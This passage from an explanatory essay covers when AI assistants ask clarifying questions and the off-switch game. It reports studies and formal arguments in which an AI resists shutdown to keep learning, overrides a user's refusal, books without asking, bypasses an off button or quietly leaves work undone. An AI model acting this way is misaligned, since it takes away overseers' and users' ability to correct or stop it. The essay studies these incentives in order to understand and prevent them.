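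They then took the version trained on programming and tried it on questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

Compared with Llama, CollabLLM asked clarifying questions 37 percentage points more often when it should have and 18 points more often when it shouldn't have. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If half of them are, the change is an improvement as long as a needed question helps at least about half as much as an unneeded one hurts. If only one in ten is, a needed question has to help about 4.4 times as much as an unneeded one hurts.

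In a study of 201 people who wrote short documents with one of three assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original Llama. Participants also spent 15.6 per cent less time with it than with the instructed model, which one participant criticised for asking the same questions over and over. However, participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so they could not stop after a good first draft. This probably made questions seem less of a burden than they are to someone in a hurry.

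### When the final rating is mistaken too

Counting later turns helps when a rater sees too little of the conversation, but not when she misjudges what she sees. Suppose half of the users who value flexibility don't notice that they can't cancel the room, and rate the booking 10. Then 80 of 100 users give it 10 and 20 give it −10, so the average reported approval of booking is 6. Asking first is still worth 5. An assistant trained on these ratings of whole exchanges learns to book without asking, even though the average true approval of booking is still 2.

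Sycophancy widens the same gap, because a system can get a good rating by agreeing with users without helping them. In Wu and colleagues' study, 88.5 per cent of participants who used the original Llama rated their document as good, although one complained that the model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

The training methods described so far avoid this problem mainly by checking the model's output against a known answer instead of using the user's rating. Zhang and colleagues compare the model's answer with the one the simulated user wanted, and programming tasks come with tests. The hotel booking has no known answer to check against, because only the user can judge whether the room suits them.

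### An assistant that learned to help while unsure

In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on what the user wants, not on the user's ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant this way, and its behavior shows how such an AI acts while it is still unsure of the goal.

The first attempt used a standard reinforcement learning method, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. It gained a point for each correct block and lost one for each wrong block. Early in training it was poor at predicting which house the player was building, so most of its blocks were wrong, and it learned not to place any. An assistant that can't yet interpret what its user does may likewise treat every booking as too risky.

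AssistanceZero, the paper's own method, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position and predicts what the player will do next. The assistant then searches possible sequences of moves and picks one that does well on those estimates. With a simulated player, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158.

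The assistant can start with work that hardly depends on the missing information. Once the player has marked the outline of a house, the assistant digs out the foundation, which nearly every plan needs, and leaves details such as decoration until it has seen more. In the trip example, the assistant would similarly collect the hotels near the venue before finding out whether the user wants to be able to cancel.

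Human players rated the helpfulness of Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant 3.1 out of 5. They gave 1.7 to an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 to the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, which is hard to apply in Minecraft because a rater can't easily say whether a single step to the left was useful.

The assistant never asked a question in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train a language model to do so. Each message would count as a move in the game, and at the end of the conversation another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the user's hidden task. They expect this to reward clarifying questions, especially for tasks too complex to describe in one or two messages. CollabLLM is trained in a similar way, but its reward also includes the judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

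### How often agents stop to ask

Current models rarely ask unprompted when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 48 computer tasks to five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, and then removed or blurred part of the instructions. Each model ran in four *harnesses*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of the runs with incomplete instructions in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 per cent in the fourth, NullClaw.

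Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have been worth. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions. The table shows the results for instructions that left something out entirely.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Respected the user's restrictions | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
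|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These figures also give a rough idea of how often the agents asked. No run succeeded without the restrictions, so the 3.2 per cent in the last column comes entirely from runs that contained a question. With complete instructions, about three-quarters of runs succeeded, which implies that agents asked in only about 4 per cent of the runs with missing restrictions. The same calculation gives nearly a third for runs with a missing goal.

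Agents seem to ask questions only when they can't continue without an answer, and a missing restriction doesn't stop them from continuing. In one scheduling task, the user didn't want the agent to use protected profile information, but the shortened request no longer mentioned this and the tools for reading it were available. It is somewhat unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it was never given, but an assistant that weighed the value of information would ask before opening private records, just as it would before booking a room it can't cancel, because a mistake could be serious and hard to undo.

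Answers to clarifying questions can be valuable, even late in a task. In Gulati and colleagues' timing study, AIs working on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that never learned of a missing constraint had a 0.56 chance of succeeding in at least one of three attempts. The chance was 0.81 when they learned of it early, and 0.68 when they learned of it 90 per cent of the way through.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for managing live computer systems. Here too, agents didn't ask more questions when their actions could do more widespread damage, apparently because knowing that an action is dangerous doesn't reveal which fact is missing. When instructions were very vague, agents had nothing specific to ask about, so they guessed or held back. They almost never refused outright. When they stopped, they either asked a question or quietly left the work undone.

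The harness mattered here too. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it often did a trial run instead and changed nothing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* conjectures that the difference depends on whether the harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. If that is right, part of a model's apparent reluctance to ask comes from the software around it, which is much easier to change than its training. More thinking doesn't seem to be a substitute, since the GPT model tested in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* asked less as its reasoning effort rose.

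An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed that information is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing. Stating an assumption works well when the user can read it before anything irreversible happens. "I've assumed you won't need to cancel" is helpful when it accompanies a recommendation, but not when it arrives with the receipt for a completed purchase. Huang and colleagues count only explicit requests, so their figures don't distinguish agents that stated an assumption from agents that didn't notice anything was missing.

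### What happens when someone tells them to ask

The low rates don't mean the models can't ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks built from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The coding agent started with an incomplete request and explicit instructions to clarify the important details, and it could question a simulated client without limit before writing any code. Three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, were also among the five that seldom asked in AM-Bench.

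| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are the shares of tasks in which the software passed every test. Asking questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the drop caused by missing requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, passed 67 per cent after questioning the client. When asked afterwards about requirements the client had fully explained, the models still got between 2.8 and 6.4 per cent of them wrong.

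The client in these tests was patient and well informed, and a second model checked its replies before the agent saw them. The gain therefore shows what questions can achieve under good conditions. It also suggests that the models in AM-Bench lacked the tendency to ask more than they lacked the ability, although the two sets of tasks differ.

Instructing an assistant to ask questions is a crude way to get useful ones, as the repetitive assistant in the CollabLLM study showed. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that programming agents left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions. An older method, which asks whenever several draft programs behave differently, asks many unnecessary ones. Training a model to decide whether to ask can apparently do better. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague requests and was right about whether to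 ask in 84 per cent of all cases, vague and clear.

Rewarding a system for every question it asks would probably make it ask too many. On software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often levelled off or declined as agents asked more, while the burden on users grew. The extra questions brought in irrelevant or unusable information that offset whatever else the agents learned. A question was also useful only if the user could answer it. Someone who reports a bug can usually say what she expected to happen, but she may not know which part of the code is responsible.

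## When can the AI be right to distrust the answer or not to ask?

A user may answer a question wrongly because she misreads it, replies in a hurry, or says what she thinks she ought to want. The main theorem about the original Off-Switch Game assumes that her answers are always right, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that uncertainty can give an AI a reason to defer even to someone who makes mistakes. Neth shows that a little error is enough to remove that reason when the AI is confident, and also questions whether an AI would always want to hear the answer.

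### How small an error is enough

The more confident version of Rob thinks that Alice's utility from the hotel could be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40. Neth now supposes that, with probability *e*, Alice's reply is the reverse of what she wants. If Rob *defers*, he proposes the hotel and then does whatever she says.

There is a 90 per cent chance that Alice would like the hotel, which is then worth 45 to her on average. She approves it with probability 1 − *e*, so these cases contribute 0.9 × 45 × (1 − *e*). There is a 10 per cent chance that she would dislike it, at an average of −5. She wrongly approves it with probability *e*, which contributes 0.1 × (−5) × *e*. Refusals contribute nothing, so

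value of deferring = 40.5(1 − *e*) − 0.5*e* = 40.5 − 41*e*.

This falls below 40 when *e* exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, so Rob does better by booking without asking if Alice answers wrongly more than about once in 82 times.

The threshold is low because Rob is confident. Alice's correct refusals save only 0.5 points on average, while each mistaken refusal loses a booking worth 45. For the less confident Rob, whose range runs from −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26*e* and booking outright is worth 10, so deferring is better as long as Alice is wrong less than about 31 per cent of the time. With a range from −1 to 99, the threshold drops to about 0.01 per cent. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob would not defer. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out what the robot does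 for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that its choice depends on only five statistics.

The figure of 1.2 per cent also assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would love as about one she would hardly care about. Suppose instead that she answers at random when her utility is between −5 and 5, and correctly otherwise. One answer in 20 is then wrong, but deferring is still worth about 40.4 because she makes mistakes only where they do little harm. The value of deferring therefore depends on which answers are wrong as well as how many.

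Some errors are easy to fix, such as a bad phone line that turns "yes" into "no". It is harder to fix the errors that arise because Alice may lie, deceive herself about what she likes, or give a misleading answer for strategic reasons. Designers could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but Neth doubts this would work, because an AI needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks. One example is playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break promises.

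### Deferring and listening

Rob could also *listen*, which means hearing Alice's reply and then choosing for himself. Suppose she is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 users like her, 900 would like the hotel, and 18 of them say no by mistake. The other 100 would dislike it, and 98 of them say no. So only 18 of the 116 users who say no would like the hotel. But those 18 would gain 45 points each from the booking, while the other 98 would lose only 5 each. Booking after a "no" gains about 2.8 points on average, so Rob books the hotel even when Alice says no and is probably right.

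At an error rate of *e*, cancelling after a "no" loses good bookings worth 40.5*e* and avoids losses of 0.5(1 − *e*) from bad ones. Rob should cancel only if the second amount is larger, which again requires *e* to be below 1.2 per cent. The two thresholds are the same because deferring differs from booking outright only when Alice says no. If the bookings she refuses are worth making on average, Rob does worse when he has to cancel them, and he will make them anyway if he is free to choose.

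| Chance of a wrong answer | Book outright | Defer | Listen, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.68 | 40 |
| 100% | 40 | −0.5 | 40.5 |

In the last row, Alice always says the opposite of what she wants. A listening Rob can reverse her answers and lose nothing, but a deferring Rob books the hotels she would dislike.

Good's theorem applies to listening to the answer but not to deferring to it, because deferring takes away Rob's option of booking after a "no". The theorem still applies to listening when the reply is doubtful, as Graves showed for one method of updating and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) shows for another.

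However, Rob's willingness to listen does not protect Alice. At an error rate of 2 per cent, he is willing to hear her answer, but he books the hotel whatever she says.

### Agents that would refuse free information

Some agents would rather not hear even a true answer. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains how this happens in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk. An agent that follows the theory evaluates an option by starting from its worst possible result and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, a 50 per cent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25 per cent.

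Their example uses lottery tickets, but it works equally well with hotel rooms. Suppose an ordinary room is worth 10 to Alice whatever her tastes. A room over the river is also worth 10 to 89 travellers in 100, who ignore the view. It is worth 20 to another 10, who love it, and 0 to the last one, who can't sleep for the noise of the water. A Rob who squares probabilities values the river room at

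0 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 10 = 9.9,

so he books the ordinary room.

Suppose Rob can first ask Alice whether she cares what is outside her window. If she does, she is one of the 11 travellers for whom the rooms differ, and the river room is worth (10/11)² × 20, or about 16.5, so Rob would book it. If she doesn't, both rooms are worth 10 and either will do. Asking therefore gives her the same prospects as booking the river room at once, which Rob currently values at 9.9. He values the ordinary room at 10, so he prefers to book it without asking. If Rob maximised expected utility, he would value the river room at 10.9 and book it with or without an answer, so asking would do no harm.

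Buchak argues that useful evidence nearly always carries some risk of being misleading, meaning that it leads the agent to a worse choice than it would have made without the evidence. The expected benefit always makes up for this risk if the agent maximises expected utility, but may not if the agent gives extra weight to bad results. Rob's refusal also depends on his expecting to change his mind. If he could commit to booking the ordinary room whatever Alice said, he would have no reason to avoid her answer.

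An agent with *imprecise probabilities*, which uses a range of probabilities when it has too little evidence for a single figure, can have a similar problem. Suppose Rob knows that half of all travellers would gain 15 points from a hotel and half would lose 10, so booking it for Alice has an expected value of 2.5. A colleague of Alice's offers an opinion, but Rob has no idea whether the colleague is always right, always wrong or somewhere in between. Once Rob has heard the opinion, the probability that Alice would like the hotel could be anything from 0 to 1. If he judges each option by its worst expected value in this range, booking is now worth −10, so he does nothing. He would do nothing whichever opinion he heard, so he would rather not hear it.

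Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) shows that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how to decide with them. Bradley and Steele favour theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that oblige it to. It also matters whether the agent is free to disregard an answer. In an example from *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), an agent's guaranteed value falls from 0 to −1/2 when it has to act on a signal, but the information can't lower that value if the agent may choose a policy that ignores the signal.

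As with Skyrms's prisoner, even an agent that maximises expected utility may refuse information if it isn't certain that it will update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives the example of Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. A small bet wins or loses $1, a large one wins $2 or loses $10, and she can also decline to bet. After seeing the first toss, she should be two-thirds confident that the second will match it. The small bet would then be worth a third of a dollar on average, and the large one would lose $2. But Ann suspects that she may read too much into the first toss, become more than 90 per cent confident and make the large bet. If she thinks the chance of that is more than one in seven, her expected winnings are higher if she doesn't look, even if she would in fact have updated correctly.

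Rob can have the same problem if his own records are faulty. Suppose he expects that he will later record 2 in 100 of Alice's replies as their opposite and then trust the record. Listening is now worth only 39.68, the same as deferring to an Alice who is wrong 2 per cent of the time, so he would do better not to hear her reply.

Neth thinks that advanced AI systems will have such doubts. Both exact updating and approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy are *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Machines can also break, and a capable AI would know that. These doubts seem a stronger reason for concern than the other two, since designers can choose not to build an AI that weights risk or uses imprecise probabilities. Neth replies that many people do care about risk in this way and may want their assistants to share that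 attitude. But none of the examples shows how often a real assistant would refuse an answer, and Ann refuses only if her doubts are considerable.

### Should an AI obey an unreliable answer?

One reply to Neth is that Rob is right not to defer. If Alice's "no" is probably a slip, or if the hotel is likely to be a great success, obeying her doesn't help her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes this case formally. In its model, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot infers her preferences from all the orders so far. With a correct model of her, an ideal robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order. The two behave alike only if she is perfectly rational. The more often she gives bad orders, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are poorer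 evidence of her preferences.

Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning is sound if his prior is reasonable. But with a wrong prior, Rob can calculate correctly and still choose badly. Suppose Alice's utility actually ranges from −40 to 60, Rob believes it ranges from −10 to 90, and she is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Rob books outright, which gives her 10 points on average, whereas deferring would have given her 18 − 26 × 0.02, or about 17.5. Listening to her answer before deciding would not have helped, because he would have overruled every refusal.

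This weakens one of the main attractions of the Off-Switch Game. Designers find it very hard to write a reward function that captures what people want, and they wouldn't have to if the AI always deferred. If it defers only when its prior is suitable, they have to get the prior right instead, which Neth presumes is equally hard.

That may be too pessimistic, since a prior can be safe without being exact. If Rob were unsure enough to use the range from −40 to 60, he would defer to Alice even if she were wrong a quarter of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers can use what they know about people to choose priors that favour deferring. But making Rob less confident than the evidence warrants would probably make him less useful, as it did in the simulated robot company.

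Neth also discusses a higher-stakes example from Russell. Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. He is fairly sure people would accept this but unsure that their answers would reflect what they want, so he goes ahead without asking. Neth argues that a single case like this could be catastrophic, and that misleading answers are too common to assume such cases will be rare. Neth sees a dilemma for attempts to prove that an AI will be beneficial. Interesting guarantees require strong assumptions about the AI and its user, which may be false of real systems. Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true, but little can be proved from them.

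### When each side knows something the other does not

An AI can have a reason not to ask even if the user never makes a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Both want the same result, the human is perfectly rational, and asking carries no penalty.

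In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
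|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks "Shall I run the code?" A user with version 1.0 could gain 3 or lose 5, so she says no. A user with version 2.0 could gain 5 or lose 1, so she says yes. The average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running the older code at once and asking only about the newer code. A user with version 2.0 still says yes and one with version 1.0 still says no. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI skips the question when a mistake would do little harm, and the user can tell which code the AI has from whether it asks.

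Garber and colleagues found that an AI can defer less when its user knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best AI policy is always to ask if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the whole number, the AI should run one type of code without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 4/3 because her extra knowledge lets them divide the decisions more effectively. Giving the AI a few more possible messages to send can also make it defer less. If the user doesn't consider what the AI's decision to ask implies, giving her more information can make the result worse.

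However, if either side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone. In the file example, the AI could ask, "This code works only on version 2.0. Shall I run it?" The user would then allow the code exactly when it worked, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so the AI would lose nothing by always asking. The AI could instead ask which version she has and decide for itself. That would also average 2, but it wouldn't leave her in control.

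Garber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples. They also argue that an AI that acts alone can be a concern even when this maximises the payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the user cares about, such as knowing what is running on her computer.

### Which remedies survive

A second question helps if wrong answers are mostly slips. Suppose Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, and Rob cancels only if she says no twice. He then loses a good booking in 0.04 per cent of the cases where she would like the hotel, and makes a bad booking in about 4 per cent of the cases where she wouldn't. With a single question, both figures would be 2 per cent. Deferring this way is worth about 40.46, compared with 40 for booking outright, and Alice can be wrong up to 10 per cent of the time before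 booking outright is better. Rob rarely has to repeat the question, because she says no only about 12 per cent of the time.

If Alice has confused the hotel with another one, she will give the same wrong answer twice, and Rob will learn nothing new from the second "no". He would do better to tell her the hotel's street and price than to ask whether she is sure, although some people's answers change with the wording of the question.

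Confirmation makes the most sense for irreversible acts. In Neth's calculation, a mistaken "no" loses the hotel for good. Suppose instead that the room stays free and Alice soon notices her mistake, so that a wrong refusal takes only 2 points from her. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 2.3*e*, and Rob should defer unless she is wrong more than about 22 per cent of the time. Similarly, waiting a year before changing the colour of the sky keeps the plan available, whereas going ahead rules out leaving the sky as it is. This argument fails when waiting is also irreversible, such as when another guest is about to take the last room.

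A model of the user's errors can also help, but it has to be roughly right. Milli and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. They recommend a robot that uses no prior and acts on whichever preferences make the human's orders most probable. This robot acts the same way whatever error rate it assumes, because a wrong rate changes how strong her preferences look but not how they rank the options. It is also at least as likely to obey her first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. This partly answers Neth's worry about priors, although the robot still obeys too little if its model leaves out something she cares about. Milli and colleagues suggest that it should obey every order for an initial period while it checks whether its model fits her orders.

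Designers can also let an AI object to a command while still letting the user overrule it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes that a machine able to refuse commands will have a command structure through which the user can override its objection. Rob could tell Alice that she has enjoyed similar hotels, then cancel if she insists. But if his range ran from −1 to 99 and she was wrong 2 per cent of the time, he would calculate that he should book even after a second "no". So the override protects her only if he has to obey it whatever he calculates.

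## Does the AI stop asking once it thinks it knows the user?

An assistant that asks only because it is unsure will ask less as it learns. In the conference trip example, it started with a 60 per cent probability that the user cares most about price, and a reliable answer was worth 4 points. If this probability, *p*, is at least one half, booking without asking has an expected rating of 20*p* − 10, and a reliable answer would raise this to 10*p*. The answer is therefore worth 10(1 − *p*) points, which is 1 point when *p* is 90 per cent and 0.1 when it is 99 per cent.

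This formula does not include what the user actually wants. Suppose the assistant finds old bookings in the user's name for cheap rooms with no right to cancel. It assumes that price-minded travellers are three times as likely to make such a booking as those who value flexibility, so each booking triples its estimate of the odds that she is price-minded. But her employer's travel office chose the rooms, and she would much rather be able to cancel.

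| Old bookings found | Probability that she is price-minded | Value of her answer, as the assistant calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 82% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 93% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.1 |

Asking would save her 10 points in every row, but if each question takes 1 point from her, the assistant stops asking after the second booking.

Eventually the assistant won't change its mind even if the user tells it what she wants unprompted. Suppose it believes that 2 per cent of travellers misstate what they want. If she says that she wants to be able to cancel, the odds that she is price-minded fall by a factor of 49. If the assistant has seen three old bookings, her statement stops it from booking the room. If it has seen four, it still thinks she is 71 per cent likely to be price-minded, so it books. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI convinced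 that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is reluctant to admit to such plain tastes.

### Staying switched on to learn more

An AI that expects to become certain later may have a reason to resist its user now. This problem is called *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument, which Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made and directed at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Russell founded CHAI, which works on assistance games.

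In the retelling, an AI has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. To apply the same argument to hotels, suppose Rob thinks Alice is equally likely to want a central room, a quiet room or a cheap room. He starts to arrange the central room, and she reaches for his off switch. He concludes that she doesn't want a central room, so the other two theories now have a probability of one half each.

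The right room is worth 100 to her and the wrong one 0. A compromise between quiet and cheap is worth 50, whichever she prefers. If Rob lets her switch him off, she will find a room herself. She knows what she wants but has less time to search, so the room she finds is worth 70.

| Rob's policy | Expected value, according to Rob |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the central room | 0 |
| Book the quiet room | 50 |
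| Book the cheap room | 50 |
| Book a compromise | 50 |
| Let Alice switch him off | 70 |
| Stay on, find out what she wants, then book it | 95 |

If Rob had only the first five policies, he would let Alice switch him off. With more theories, his guesses would be worse and he would have an even stronger reason to defer. This is the argument for making an AI uncertain about its goal. The sixth policy undermines that argument, because Rob could avoid the off switch, lose perhaps 5 points learning which room she wants, and then act alone.

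Rob is still unsure, as the off-switch argument requires, but he expects to find out, so he compares 95 with 70 today. In an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Yudkowsky notes that an AI stops exploring, even while uncertain, when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its doubts. If it can foresee that moment, it has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

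The argument applies most clearly to very capable systems. An ideal reasoner can't expect new evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have shifted them. So if Rob's designers can predict that he will end up wanting to run Alice's travel without interference, and Rob is at least as good at prediction as they are, he can predict this too and will act accordingly now. An assistant that never looks ahead wouldn't reason this way.

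*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows the same incentive in an off-switch game that lasts 100 rounds. One action loses 1 point and another gains 1. The AI proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing this round and propose the other action in the next. The post suggests giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but keeps the AI running. If the human could have said "wait" but still orders a shutdown, the AI can infer that it has nothing good to offer, provided it considers that possible. All of Rob's theories imply that some hotel would please Alice, so he would probably take a shutdown order for a mistake.

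Rob lets Alice take over because he believes that what she does depends on what she wants. If that is true, he can learn what she wants by watching her. Designers might try to prevent this by making him believe that he can never find out what she wants. But if he thought he could learn nothing from her behaviour, he would have no reason to defer to her, and would choose the action that did best on average across his theories of what she wants.

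Rob may also be wrong to value a shutdown at only 70. Alice might switch him off to have him repaired, and a repaired Rob might find a room worth 97. He would then prefer the shutdown to his sixth policy, but only if he believed that he needed repairing and that the repaired version would be better.

### Is the prior to blame?

If one of Rob's theories is right, his refusal to switch off is good for Alice, who gets 95 points instead of 70. The refusal harms her only if all his theories are wrong. Suppose she reached for the switch because she had decided to stay with her sister, who lives near the venue. Staying there is worth 80 points to her, and paying for a hotel room she has no use for is worth −40. Rob stays on, asks whether she would like somewhere quiet or somewhere cheap, and books a room. She still stays with her sister, but she ends up with 40 points instead of the 80 she would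 have had if she could have stopped him.

Russell's main reply to MIRI is that its example depends on an error like this one. The AI is completely certain of something false, which he says could happen only if its prior gave every other possibility, including the truth, a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. If Rob had given even a 1 per cent probability to Alice not wanting a hotel, her reaction to his first proposal would have raised it. He might still have stayed on, but he would have asked whether she needed a room at all and then booked nothing.

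Russell also applies the off-switch argument to the sixth policy. Staying on to observe is an action like any other, so the AI should propose it and let the human refuse, unless it is certain that observing is harmless. Russell sees no problem if observing really is harmless. But the AI judges that using the same set of theories, so if the set leaves out the true one, the AI could be certain and wrong.

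Russell also doesn't think that the AI's final goal must be exactly right. If pursuing it gave people at least 99.9 per cent of what they would get from the true goal, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. But this condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because it concerns results. A goal can look almost right and still lead to a terrible plan when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it, as Carey argued about predicted approval.

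Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can supply a suitable prior. He expects that every learning rule people now know how to state would leave the AI with a goal far from human values, even after it had gathered all the evidence worth having. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the AI off, but it still would not accept being switched off. If the designers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them put it back. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

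The two positions are closer than they appear, because both imply that an uncertain AI still needs a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given all the evidence it could collect. Such a procedure is hard to write even with unlimited data. If Alice keeps booking flights at 6 a.m. and missing them, her bookings alone can't show whether she likes early flights or misjudges how easily she gets up. The AI also needs an account of how people make mistakes, and more bookings won't correct that account if it is wrong. Many researchers value corrigibility because it might protect people when the procedure is flawed, but deference that comes from uncertainty doesn't provide that protection.

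The arrangement could still be useful for a time, because the limit may be a long way off and an uncertain assistant has reasons to ask until then. Cognitive science might also keep pace with AI, so that designers always have a prior good enough for current systems. That seems most plausible if the arrangement has to last only a short while, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science themselves.

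### When the model leaves something out

*Should Robots be Obedient?* also tests what happens when a robot has the wrong list of things a person might care about. Milli and colleagues simulated a person who orders the robot to take one of ten actions in each round. Every action has ten features with random values, and her preferences are random weights on those features. She tends to order good actions but makes mistakes. As they recommend, the robot acts on the weights that best explain her orders so far.

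Some of the simulated robots used a list that left out features that mattered to the user. They obeyed less often than they should have, and the user could end up with less reward than if they had followed every order. Other robots had extra, irrelevant features on their list. These obeyed more often than a robot with the correct list, and they still earned the user more reward than blind obedience would have.

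Suppose Rob tracks only price and distance from the venue, and assumes that people like low prices and short walks. Alice, who also cares about noise, tells him to book a hotel that is further away and costs more than another. No weighting of price and distance makes this the best choice, so Rob treats the order as a mistake and books the other hotel. If his model had included noise, he could have explained her order. Irrelevant features, such as the colour of the curtains, only give him more ways to explain her orders and so make him more willing to follow them. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers include too many features rather than too few.

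The suggested initial period of obedience lets the robot detect when its list of features is incomplete. If the list is complete, the weights that best explain a single order should nearly always favour the action the user ordered. After obeying the first ten orders, the robot checks whether the weights inferred from each order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often wouldn't have, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check earned more reward than one without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were.

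A similar check might have helped Rob with Alice's sister. Ordinary updating only moves probability between the theories he already has. To discover that he needs a new one, he has to notice that her behaviour is surprising under all of them.

### A sign error

A robot can have the right list of features and still be wrong about whether something is good or bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, adapts the model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* to study this error. In the basic game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. Nine in ten robots have the correct reward function, but the tenth has a sign error and believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

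A faulty robot is as uncertain as the others about which case it is in, but it prefers the risky action in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. This causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other game goes as well as possible, the average is about −1.

Carey then adds an off button, which the human can press after the robot has chosen the risky action but before any harm occurs. A faulty robot ignores the button if it can decide for itself whether to obey. If designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and press the button whenever a robot disobeys. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

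But a faulty robot will bypass the button if it can find a way, and the large loss returns. Carey tries rewarding the robot for accepting a shutdown. A large reward makes the working robots shut down too, so they achieve nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would expect to get from continuing works only if bypassing the button leaves the robot worse off. If the robot gains even slightly from bypassing the button, for example by reusing the button's parts, it will bypass it.

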